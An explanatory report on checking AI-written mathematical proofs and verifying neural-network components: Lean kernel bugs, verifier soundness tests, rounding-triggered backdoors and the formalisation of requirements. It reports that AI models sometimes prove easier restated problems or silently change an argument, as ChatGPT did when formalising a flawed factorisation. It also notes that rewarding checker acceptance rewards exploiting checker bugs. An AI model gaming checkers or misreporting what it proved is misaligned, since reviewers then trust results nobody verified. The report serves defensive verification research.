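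In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (2026). The Lean Kernel Arena includes a 1.5-gigabyte test, "navier-stokes-euler", apparently made from OpenAI's Lean files. The official kernel checks it in about 11 minutes of computing time.

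OpenAI's next release was much larger and only partly formalised. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

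A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one that had been verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Mathematicians still have to read those arguments and look for mistakes themselves.

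Outsiders also can't check a proof that hasn't been released. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it.

Developers can also use Lean to prove that software meets a specification. One example is lean-zip, a file-compression program that its developers built largely with AI agents and proved correct in Lean. A later search found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker crash the program through a part that had no specification. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run.

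### Errors in the checkers

A kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a correction for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A hostile program could have used the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. However, the program would have had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could have cheated in simpler ways.

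Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and the Lean kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive integer and repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. Lean normally checks this part before a definition reaches the kernel, but the disproof's definition went directly to the kernel.

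An independent checker, nanoda, examined the part that the kernel had skipped, but a week-old version still accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug that had just been corrected. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because the relevant code was ported from the kernel. De Moura still considers independent checking worthwhile, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, but he advises users to keep both checkers up to date. The Lean release of 10 August corrected several more soundness bugs in the kernel.

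A fault outside the kernel can also mislead users. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up text, which the security company had found while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review.

A mathematician working in good faith is unlikely to run into such bugs. But developers who reward an AI system whenever a checker accepts its proof also reward it for exploiting bugs in the checker. The Lean manual recommends different precautions for honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, and for possibly malicious ones. It seems prudent to treat AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, whether or not AI systems have intentions. People are also using AI models to find and fix these bugs.

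### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement it receives. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) described putting contradictory assumptions in front of a theorem so that anything follows from them. He called such problems rare so far and argued that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The guide *Adversarial inputs* adds that a file can redefine a basic notion somewhere a referee is unlikely to look. For example, if a file defines "collide" so that nothing can ever collide, its proof that two cars never collide is worthless.

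Lean's developers provide a program called comparator that addresses some of these problems. A person writes the statement in one file, and the AI system puts its proof in another. According to the Lean documentation, a successful check guarantees that the proof is of the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and has passed the kernel. Somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof. The Collatz bug also got past comparator, which relies on the kernel.

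The Lean proof may also differ from the explanation that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader could wrongly take this as confirmation of the original argument.

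Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the written paper bounds the output of an operation using four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. They don't say whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. For a car's controller, such a mismatch would matter less if the formal theorem were the right one, but engineers who copied the written explanation into an assurance case would be relying on an argument nobody had verified.

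### What remains in the trusted base

For the braking network, even a complete chain of proofs depends on the following:

- **The checker.** This includes the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on, and the axioms it accepts.
- **The formal statement.** If "safe" means only that the gap stays above zero, the theorem doesn't exclude a gap of one centimetre.
- **The description of the network.** Neural-network verifiers usually read a network from a file in a format called ONNX. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the format has no formal definition. They also note that verification may assume exact real numbers, while actual networks calculate with rounded ones.
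- **The model of the surroundings.** The proof assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. The brakes must also deliver what the network commands, even on a wet road, and the sensors must report the gap and the closing speed correctly.
- **The installation.** The network in the car has to be the one that the engineers verified.

This list doesn't include the AI system that searched for the certificate, the training data or the training method, but the remaining items are still considerable. Errors in the kernel are easier to look for than errors in the model of the surroundings, because other people can write a second kernel and compare the two.

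### Which properties have certificates

Certificates are possible only for properties that somebody can write down precisely in terms of a component's inputs and outputs.

| Property | Certificate |
|---|---|
| A steering command always stays within fixed limits | Yes: a proof that bounds the network's output |
| A compressed network gives nearly the same output as the original for the same inputs | Yes, for a stated region of inputs |
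| A collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | Yes, for stated ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| A modelled controller settles at its point of rest | Yes: a Lyapunov function |
| The detector finds every pedestrian | None known |
| A language model answers honestly | None known |

The aircraft property comes from ACAS Xu, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe as the oldest benchmark for neural-network verification. The network receives five measurements and outputs one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software were able to write nine properties for it because each measurement has a known physical meaning, unlike a single pixel in a camera image.

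For most networks that process images, the inputs that can occur in use have no precise definition. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that researchers usually approximate them with small regions around the training examples. A proof about those regions doesn't cover a pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in the training data. Honesty is hard to specify for a different reason. A formula for it would have to relate a model's words to what it treats as true, and nobody knows how to reliably determine what it treats as true from its weights. A checker therefore has no formal statement of honesty to work on at present, though such certificates may still be possible.

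Engineers can sometimes prove how a system will behave, assuming its perception is accurate enough. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing such assumptions into explicit contracts between components. They would use large AI models to draft the contracts, and independent tools to check the drafts wherever correctness has a formal definition. In the braking example, the contract might require that the perception system never overestimate the gap by more than 5 metres. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, braking in time takes 40 metres, so a measured gap of more than 45 metres would guarantee enough room. Engineers can prove that this guarantee follows from the contract, but only tests can show whether the perception system stays within the 5-metre limit.

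## Proofs about neural networks and errors in the tools that make them

The safety argument for the braking network relies on a neural-network verifier to prove that the network always brakes hard enough. A verifier either proves such a property for every input in a given region, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs.

### How a verifier proves a bound

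Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, a node that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. The network computes the distance between its inputs, so its largest output is 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output is always below 1.5.

The simplest method carries the range of possible values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first node outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second node does too, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too weak, because it allows both nodes to output 1 at once, which no input can make happen.

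The verifier can do better by splitting the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second node outputs 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first node outputs 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

Branch and bound repeats these two steps. The verifier bounds the output, splits the problem if the bound is too weak, and bounds each part again, until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can split the inputs instead of the nodes. Cutting the square of possible inputs into four equal squares lets the verifier prove the same bound, because in two of them one node always outputs 0, and in the other two neither node outputs more than 0.5.

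Since each additional node can double the number of cases, tighter bounds save a lot of work. The leading tools use straight lines instead of plain ranges. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applied to both nodes, this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

with no splitting at all. The lines rarely fit together so neatly in larger networks, and the verifier then has to split anyway. Many tools also look for a counterexample before they start on a proof. Had the engineer asked for an output below 0.9, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would have settled the matter.

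### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, each with a total time limit of six hours. Some examples show the range:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
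| Quadrotor controller with its Lyapunov function | 275 | 6 | The system settles down |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays safe from every state the certificate accepts |
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the positions of the aircraft |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to the image don't change its class |
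| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The same |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The same, for changes to one pixel, several or all |

The competition posed problems of these sizes, but the tools did not solve all of them. On the 16 sets that at least half of the teams had voted for, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Those sets did not include VGGNet-16.

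A network's size alone is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it is. The vision transformers, a type of network related to language models, had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The property allowed each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The competition also included an object detector. The verifier had to prove that the detector would still find the same object with at least one box after a small change to the image. SMIRK's developers would want a similar proof, but the competition's detector used 52-by-52-pixel images, far smaller than those from SMIRK's camera.

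For text, the competition used a classifier with about 4,000 adjustable numbers. A language model first turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier had to show that the classifier gave the right answer at every point in a box containing several rewordings of the same sentence. One of the two tasks was to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces its input.

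Controllers are harder to verify because each output affects the next input, so a proof about one pass through the network does not show what happens after a thousand. Some tools, such as CORA, can calculate the set of states the system can reach over a fixed period. The competition's controller problems instead use learned certificates. For nine control tasks, the researchers combined the controller, the equations of motion and a learned safety certificate into a single network. The verifier must prove, for every state within fixed limits, that the states the certificate accepts are safe and that the system never leaves those states.

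Both kinds of controller problem are small, with at most six variables. In the quadrotor problem, a small network trained to approximate the real equations computes the motion, so a proof applies to the approximation. In another problem, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The problem's designers put an image generator in front of the controller, which reduces the inputs to the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. That makes the problem manageable, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

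### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

A claim that no counterexample exists is hard to check without a proof, and in the 2023 competition this let a serious error through. The α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of problems on vision transformers, and another tool, Marabou, reported every one as proved. No other tool found a counterexample, so nothing contradicted the result, and a program that always answered "proved" would have looked just as good. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's claim later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver it relied on.

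Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also work on α,β-CROWN, therefore built networks with planted counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a small margin and to classify everything around them correctly, even under attack. These goals conflict, but without the second, a verifier's preliminary search would find the counterexample and the tool would never attempt a proof.

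After training, the researchers ran much stronger attacks and kept only the planted counterexamples that those attacks failed to find. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs. Each network also came with ordinary problems that had no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

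Zhou and colleagues report their results as percentages for each network. Converted into counts, they come to:

| Verifier | Planted counterexamples in networks it supports | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting nodes | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting nodes | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
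| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

The false passes of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to calculate bounds. The error was in its code for average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. The code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so when windows overlapped, the library calculated wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since corrected this. Agreement between two such tools on a proof is weak evidence wherever both depend on the same code.

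Marabou's 29 false passes occurred on one network with a smooth type of node and on two vision transformers. On the transformers, it "proved" 19 of 20 false properties. Its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version had no false passes, but it no longer supported vision transformers.

The test found no errors in PyRAT's proofs, which is encouraging, but PyRAT also proved less and so had fewer chances to be wrong. It proved 25% of the ordinary problems for the simplest group of image networks, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved between 35% and 47.5%. The test used small artificial networks, so its results do not give the error rate to expect in practice.

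### Why the error count depends on the hardware

The organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know the right answers. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the violation is real, every tool that reported a proof was wrong. A tool gains 10 points for each correct result and loses 150 for each incorrect one.

This procedure had a new problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated the property on the machine where a tool had found them but not on the organisers' machine. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. A counterexample had to violate the property exactly to count in the first set, but could fall short by up to one millionth in the second.

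| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples, no tolerance | The same, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The other two tools, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no errors under either rule. SobolBox is a special case because it estimates the range of outputs from sampled points, and its developer calls its positive verdicts unsound.

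The more lenient rule produces more errors because it accepts more counterexamples, which contradict more proofs. NeuralSAT's accepted proofs fell from 1,382 to 1,370, and its errors rose by 12. For each of the other four tools, the fall in accepted proofs also equals the rise in errors. Some of the contradicted proofs may still be correct. In the two-input example, the output always stays below 1.0000005, but the lenient rule would count the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 as a counterexample because it comes within a millionth of violating this property.

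The differences between machines come from rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order varies with the hardware and software. The teams could choose between three types of machine, two of which had different graphics processors. An output that barely crosses the limit on one machine may stay just inside it on another.

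Kaulen and colleagues suggest searching for counterexamples that hold on all hardware. The 2025 competition also included two sets of problems with known answers. One was a version of SoundnessBench, and the other consisted of logic puzzles rewritten as networks. The organisers are considering using known answers to score future competitions.

### The network on paper and the network in the car

Rounding also makes the network that runs in the car differ from the exact network that a verifier typically reasons about. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the two are different mathematical objects, and that a proof about the exact network need not hold for the one in the car.

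Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the range between them is certain to contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that this range can still exclude the number a deployed network computes, unless the verifier accounts for the order in which the network adds numbers.

One of their constructions adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³. In the common 64-bit format this gives 512, which is the exact answer. Starting with 2⁵³ and then adding the ones gives a different result. Above 2⁵³ the format can represent only even numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Each of the 512 ones is lost this way, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. A verifier that adds in the first order obtains the range from 512 to 512, which does not include the 0 from the second order.

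If engineers know the exact order of operations and precision that the deployed network uses, a verifier can use the same ones and avoid the problem. Otherwise, it needs the orders that produce the smallest and largest results. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find these orders. They suspect that no fast method exists for the general case.

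To test real tools, they hid sums of this kind in a network that recognises handwritten digits. An unexpected result from a sum switched on a backdoor that changed the network's answers, cutting its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. One backdoor responded to whether the network ran with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Three others responded to the order of addition. The easiest of these three to trigger switched on in five of eight combinations of software, processor and number of images processed at once.

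The researchers then ran ten verifier set-ups on these networks. All ten detected the easiest order-based backdoor, but six missed a harder one. All ten missed the hardest one, which used the 512 ones, but it never triggered in any of the eight combinations, so that threat is theoretical so far. All ten also missed the backdoor that responded to precision, and that backdoor worked as designed.

All of this assumes that somebody has tampered with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked at whether ordinary networks are also at risk. He studied a faster kind of check, which calculates a single number L for each pair of classes. L limits how quickly the gap between their scores can change as the input changes. If m is the winning class's lead over another class, no change of size ε or less can reverse their order as long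 as

m > L · ε.

For example, a lead of 3 is enough when L = 5 and ε = 0.5. L is usually an overestimate, so it seemed possible that the excess would offset any rounding errors.

Murray tested a program that certifies that no image within a given distance of a test image receives a different class. Researchers had formally proved the program correct for exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image networks running with 32-bit numbers, he found images that the program certified although an image within the certified distance received a different class. But these distances were tiny, at most about two millionths. At the distances researchers normally use, his search did not refute any test image's certificate.

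The result changed when Murray altered the weights. He added a huge constant to the nodes of one layer and subtracted its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but rounding makes it produce large errors. The altered digit network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These figures are minimums because his search could have missed other counterexamples.

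Rounding is mainly a concern when the network comes from someone the engineers don't trust, or when its numbers are unusually large. Engineers can't use a proof in exact arithmetic to distinguish these cases from harmless ones.

To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires the winning output to lead by that much more. His certifier rejected every image for which he had found a counterexample, and certified nothing at the normal distances on the altered networks. The stricter requirement reduced the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.17% for handwritten digits, and from 35.95% to 16.96% for the colour photographs. The figure for photographs recovered to 27.52% when he measured rounding errors in the trained network instead of assuming the worst case. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing.

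Murray's method covers standard floating-point arithmetic, but not special hardware that departs from the standard. Researchers seem to differ on what a claim of soundness should include. Murray lists two older verifiers, DeepPoly and DeepZ, as sound for networks that use rounded arithmetic, although both missed two of the backdoors that Szász and colleagues planted.

AI helped verify AI components in Murray's work. He developed the theory and its formal proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. He reviewed the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself. The certifier that produced the figures is a separate Python program, also written with AI, and no formal proof covers it.

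### Proofs that a second program can check

Checkable proofs about networks with ReLU nodes are structured as proof trees. Each branching point splits into two cases, and each end point, or leaf, contains evidence that its case allows no counterexample. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in a version of Marabou.

The two-input network needs a tree with two leaves. To prove that y stays below 1.5, the verifier assumes the opposite, y ≥ 1.5, and looks for a contradiction in each case. Call the outputs of the two nodes f₁ and f₂. In the case where x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the first node passes on its input, which gives the equations

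f₁ − x₁ + x₂ = 0 and y − f₁ − f₂ = 0.

The second node receives x₂ − x₁, which can't be positive here, so f₂ = 0. The verifier records this step as a lemma with its own short proof. It then multiplies both equations by −1 and adds them, which gives

x₁ − x₂ + f₂ − y = 0.

The left-hand side has a maximum of −0.5, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, f₂ = 0 and y = 1.5. It can never be 0, so this case contains no counterexample. The leaf stores the pair of multipliers (−1, −1) as evidence. The other leaf is the same with x₁ and x₂ exchanged.

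Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers always exist when a case is impossible. Suppose that the equations are A · v = 0, and that each variable vᵢ lies between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. No solution exists exactly when some list of multipliers w combines the equations into a sum c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ whose largest possible value is negative:

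Σ cᵢuᵢ (over all cᵢ > 0) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over all cᵢ < 0) < 0.

Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition. The checker also confirms that the splits cover every case.

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) say they know of only one formally verified checker for proofs about neural networks. It is limited to small networks because it doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers use. Their verifier, PICID, writes its proofs in a standard format called Alethe, which an existing program, Carcara, can check with exact arithmetic. Carcara has no formal proof of correctness, but it is much smaller than PICID and comes from a different group of tools. Other software can translate Alethe proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle.

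More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID returned a wrong verdict on one problem, and the proof record showed which steps could have caused it. Without such a record, the wrong verdict might have looked the same as a correct one.

### What the proofs cost

A proof grows with the number of splits. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only 300 nodes each, the average Marabou proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Of 180 problems, 57 failed because the computer, which had 16 gigabytes of memory, ran out.

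Many of the recorded lemmas are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues trace backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas it depends on, and discard the rest. They also drop a lemma if the contradiction still holds without it. In the example, the sum in the leaf could be at most −0.5, so a lemma that lowers it by only 0.2 could be dropped. These steps cut the average ACAS Xu proof to about 53,000 lists and its checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took about 11% longer. The number of properties proved rose from 82 to 104, and only 11 problems still ran out of memory, though another 21 exceeded the five-hour limit.

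The largest networks in these experiments had 1,750 nodes. On those, checking an original proof took about 27 minutes on average, longer than the verification itself. Four of Isac and colleagues' six test sets came from VNN-COMP, and these were all the VNN-COMP sets that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. A pedestrian detector with millions of parameters is far too large for this method.

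Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose shrinking the network before producing a proof about it. Their method merges nodes with similar ranges and replaces some fixed numbers in the next layer with ranges wide enough to cover the difference caused by merging. The complete proof has two parts, one about the smaller network and one showing that the result carries over to the original. They expect this to shorten proofs but leave its evaluation to future work.

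### Which errors a checked proof removes

A checked proof would help with some of these errors but not with others.

| Error | Would a checked proof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A faulty solver reports an impossible case that isn't impossible | Yes: no valid multipliers exist |
| Rounding inside the verifier leads to a wrong verdict | Yes, if the checker uses exact arithmetic |
| SobolBox concludes from samples that a property holds | Yes: samples provide no proof |
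| The verifier misreads a layer, such as average pooling | Only if its equations for the layer are still correct |
| A counterexample fails on another machine | No: this concerns counterexamples, not proofs |
| The deployed network rounds differently | No: the proof is about exact arithmetic |

Marabou's false passes on vision transformers probably belong in the first row, but current proof-producing tools would not have caught them. PICID handles only ReLU nodes, and the version of Marabou that Isac and colleagues used handles only piecewise-linear nodes. Vision transformers contain operations that neither tool supports.

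Misread layers are a problem because the checker receives equations rather than the network. PICID simplifies the network and translates it into equations, and its proofs don't cover this step. If the translation contained the pooling error, PICID could produce a valid proof about a slightly different network. Someone would have to check the translation separately, for example by comparing the outputs of the equations and the network on the same inputs.

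Engineers can deal with rounding by adding a bound on the rounding error to the proof. In the two-input example, the output is at most 1 in exact arithmetic and the limit is 1.5, so the deployed network stays within the limit if rounding changes its output by less than 0.5. For inputs between 0 and 1 and a network this small, the rounding error is far below that. For a network with planted sums like the 512 ones, the error could exceed any reasonable margin, and the engineers would have to reject the network or fix the order in which it adds.

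## Whether the specification says what was meant

Even a proof that allows for rounding is of little use if the specification doesn't match what its author meant. Suppose a developer needs a program that sorts a list, and specifies that the output must be in increasing order but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, so even a perfect verifier would pass it.

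*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a collection of 3,234 pairs, each containing an English requirement and a formal statement of it. Some of the pairs are for programs in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. In 182 of these, the English and the formal version disagree, yet Dafny verifies every one. These pairs were meant to disagree and still pass, so the result isn't a typical failure rate, but Dafny can't detect the disagreement because it doesn't process the English.

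### Pedestrians and pixels

With perception, the difficulty starts before anyone makes a mistake. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, give "Always detect pedestrians" as a requirement that an autonomous car might have. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, it would read

G(present → detected),

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then". A program can read "detected" from the network's output. But "present" has no definition in terms of the 360,960 pixels in one of SMIRK's camera images. Any program that worked it out from the pixels would itself be a pedestrian detector, and engineers would have to verify that one too.

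Engineers can avoid this problem by setting the requirement for the whole vehicle. Agogino notes in *AI Verification Tools*, a NASA slide presentation, that they can do this even when the perception component is complex. For example, "the car never hits a pedestrian" can be checked using the positions and speeds that a simulator records. Someone still has to work out how good the detector must be for the car to meet that requirement.

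### From an English sentence to a monitor

Mavridou and colleagues, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, propose using AI models to connect English requirements with images. Their plan has two parts, REACT for the requirements and SemaLens for the images. In their example, an experimental rover that is following a path must keep moving and complete the segment by reaching a traffic cone. The plan works as follows:

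1. A language model rewrites the requirement in restricted English, which has a limited grammar and only one meaning per sentence. Because the original is ambiguous, the model usually produces several versions.
2. REACT works out where the versions differ and shows an engineer example runs of the rover. The engineer accepts or rejects each run until one version remains.
3. A tool such as NASA's FRET translates that version into temporal logic.
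4. SemaLens checks the resulting formula against a sequence of camera images, using a vision-language model to decide what each image shows.

Writing a requirement in restricted English is like filling in a form. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), an engineer using FRET must name the component and its response, and can add the mode of operation, a condition, a probability and the timing.

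To see how the second step works, take two possible readings of the rover requirement:

A: G(on_path → F cone)

B: G(on_path → (on_path U cone))

F means "now or at some later point" and U means "until". Under reading A, a rover on the path must eventually reach the cone. Under reading B, it must also stay on the path until it gets there. A run in which the rover leaves the path to take a shortcut to the cone satisfies A but not B. An engineer who accepts this run rules out B without having to read either formula.

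A conventional program can find such runs. It converts each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and then accepts or rejects it. It then operates both automata side by side and searches for a run that only one of them accepts. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent. If one does, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) points out that a single run is enough for the comparison, because either answer eliminates one of the formulas. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) extends this to larger groups by searching for runs that one candidate accepts and all the others reject.

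The engineer sees only the differences between the candidates. Both A and B allow the rover to take a week to reach the cone, so comparing them would never raise the question of a deadline.

### Exact logic and learned predicates

The formula refers to two predicates, each true or false of a given image: the rover is on the path, and it has encountered the cone. SemaLens evaluates them with CLIP, a vision-language model that turns both images and captions into lists of numbers. A predicate counts as true of an image if the similarity score between the image's list and the list for the predicate's caption is above 0.4. In the published example, the monitor reports success from the third image onward.

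A lower threshold would produce more false sightings of the cone but fewer misses. An image might also match a caption about a cone while the rover is still some distance away. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models handle complex spatial relationships poorly. They describe their work as a "research idea paper" and report no evaluation of the whole system.

The logic that combines the predicates is exact, but its inputs can be wrong. Suppose that CLIP misjudges 2% of images and that its errors are independent. The probability that it judges all 50 images in a sequence correctly is

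0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive images look alike. Fully correct sequences would then be more common, but the errors would come in clusters.

Some formulas are more sensitive to these errors than others. If the requirement is only that the rover encounters the cone at some point, one false sighting satisfies it. At a 2% rate of false sightings, the monitor would have a 0.64 probability of wrongly reporting success on a 50-image run with no cone. Under reading A, a sighting counts only for the moments up to and including it, so if the rover stays on the path to the end, the verdict depends mainly on the last image.

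*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) evaluated a related kind of monitor in a setting where the true state was known. For requirements to reach or avoid something, the monitor agreed with an exact monitor more than 96% of the time. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was between 0.80 and 0.85. If misses and false alarms are equally common, a score of 0.80 means the monitor misses one event in five. Agreement can still exceed 96% if events are rare, because "nothing happened" is then usually the right answer.

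### How accurately language models formalise requirements

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to translate them into temporal logic. It got 49 right, or 44%. It found 98.5% of the basic statements in the requirements but often combined them incorrectly. The researchers' own method translated 88.4% of the requirements correctly. It uses a language model to break each requirement into a tree of parts, then fixed rules to assemble the formula.

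In one requirement, a navigation system's output "will be set" to one of four types of computation once a certain mode is active. GPT-4o left out the operator F ("eventually"), so its formula required the output to be set immediately. A verifier using that formula would wrongly report an error in a correct system that takes a moment to respond.

Another requirement is that the system shall use a weighted average of two sensor modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Ma and colleagues consider GPT-4o's translation wrong because it treats the exceptions as extra conditions instead of using "until". But their own formula is debatable, because the usual definition of "until" requires one of the exceptions to happen eventually. A flight on which both modules keep working and GPS never returns would therefore violate it.

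Newer models do better, though the tests differ. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The most common errors were:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
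| A basic statement is badly formulated | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
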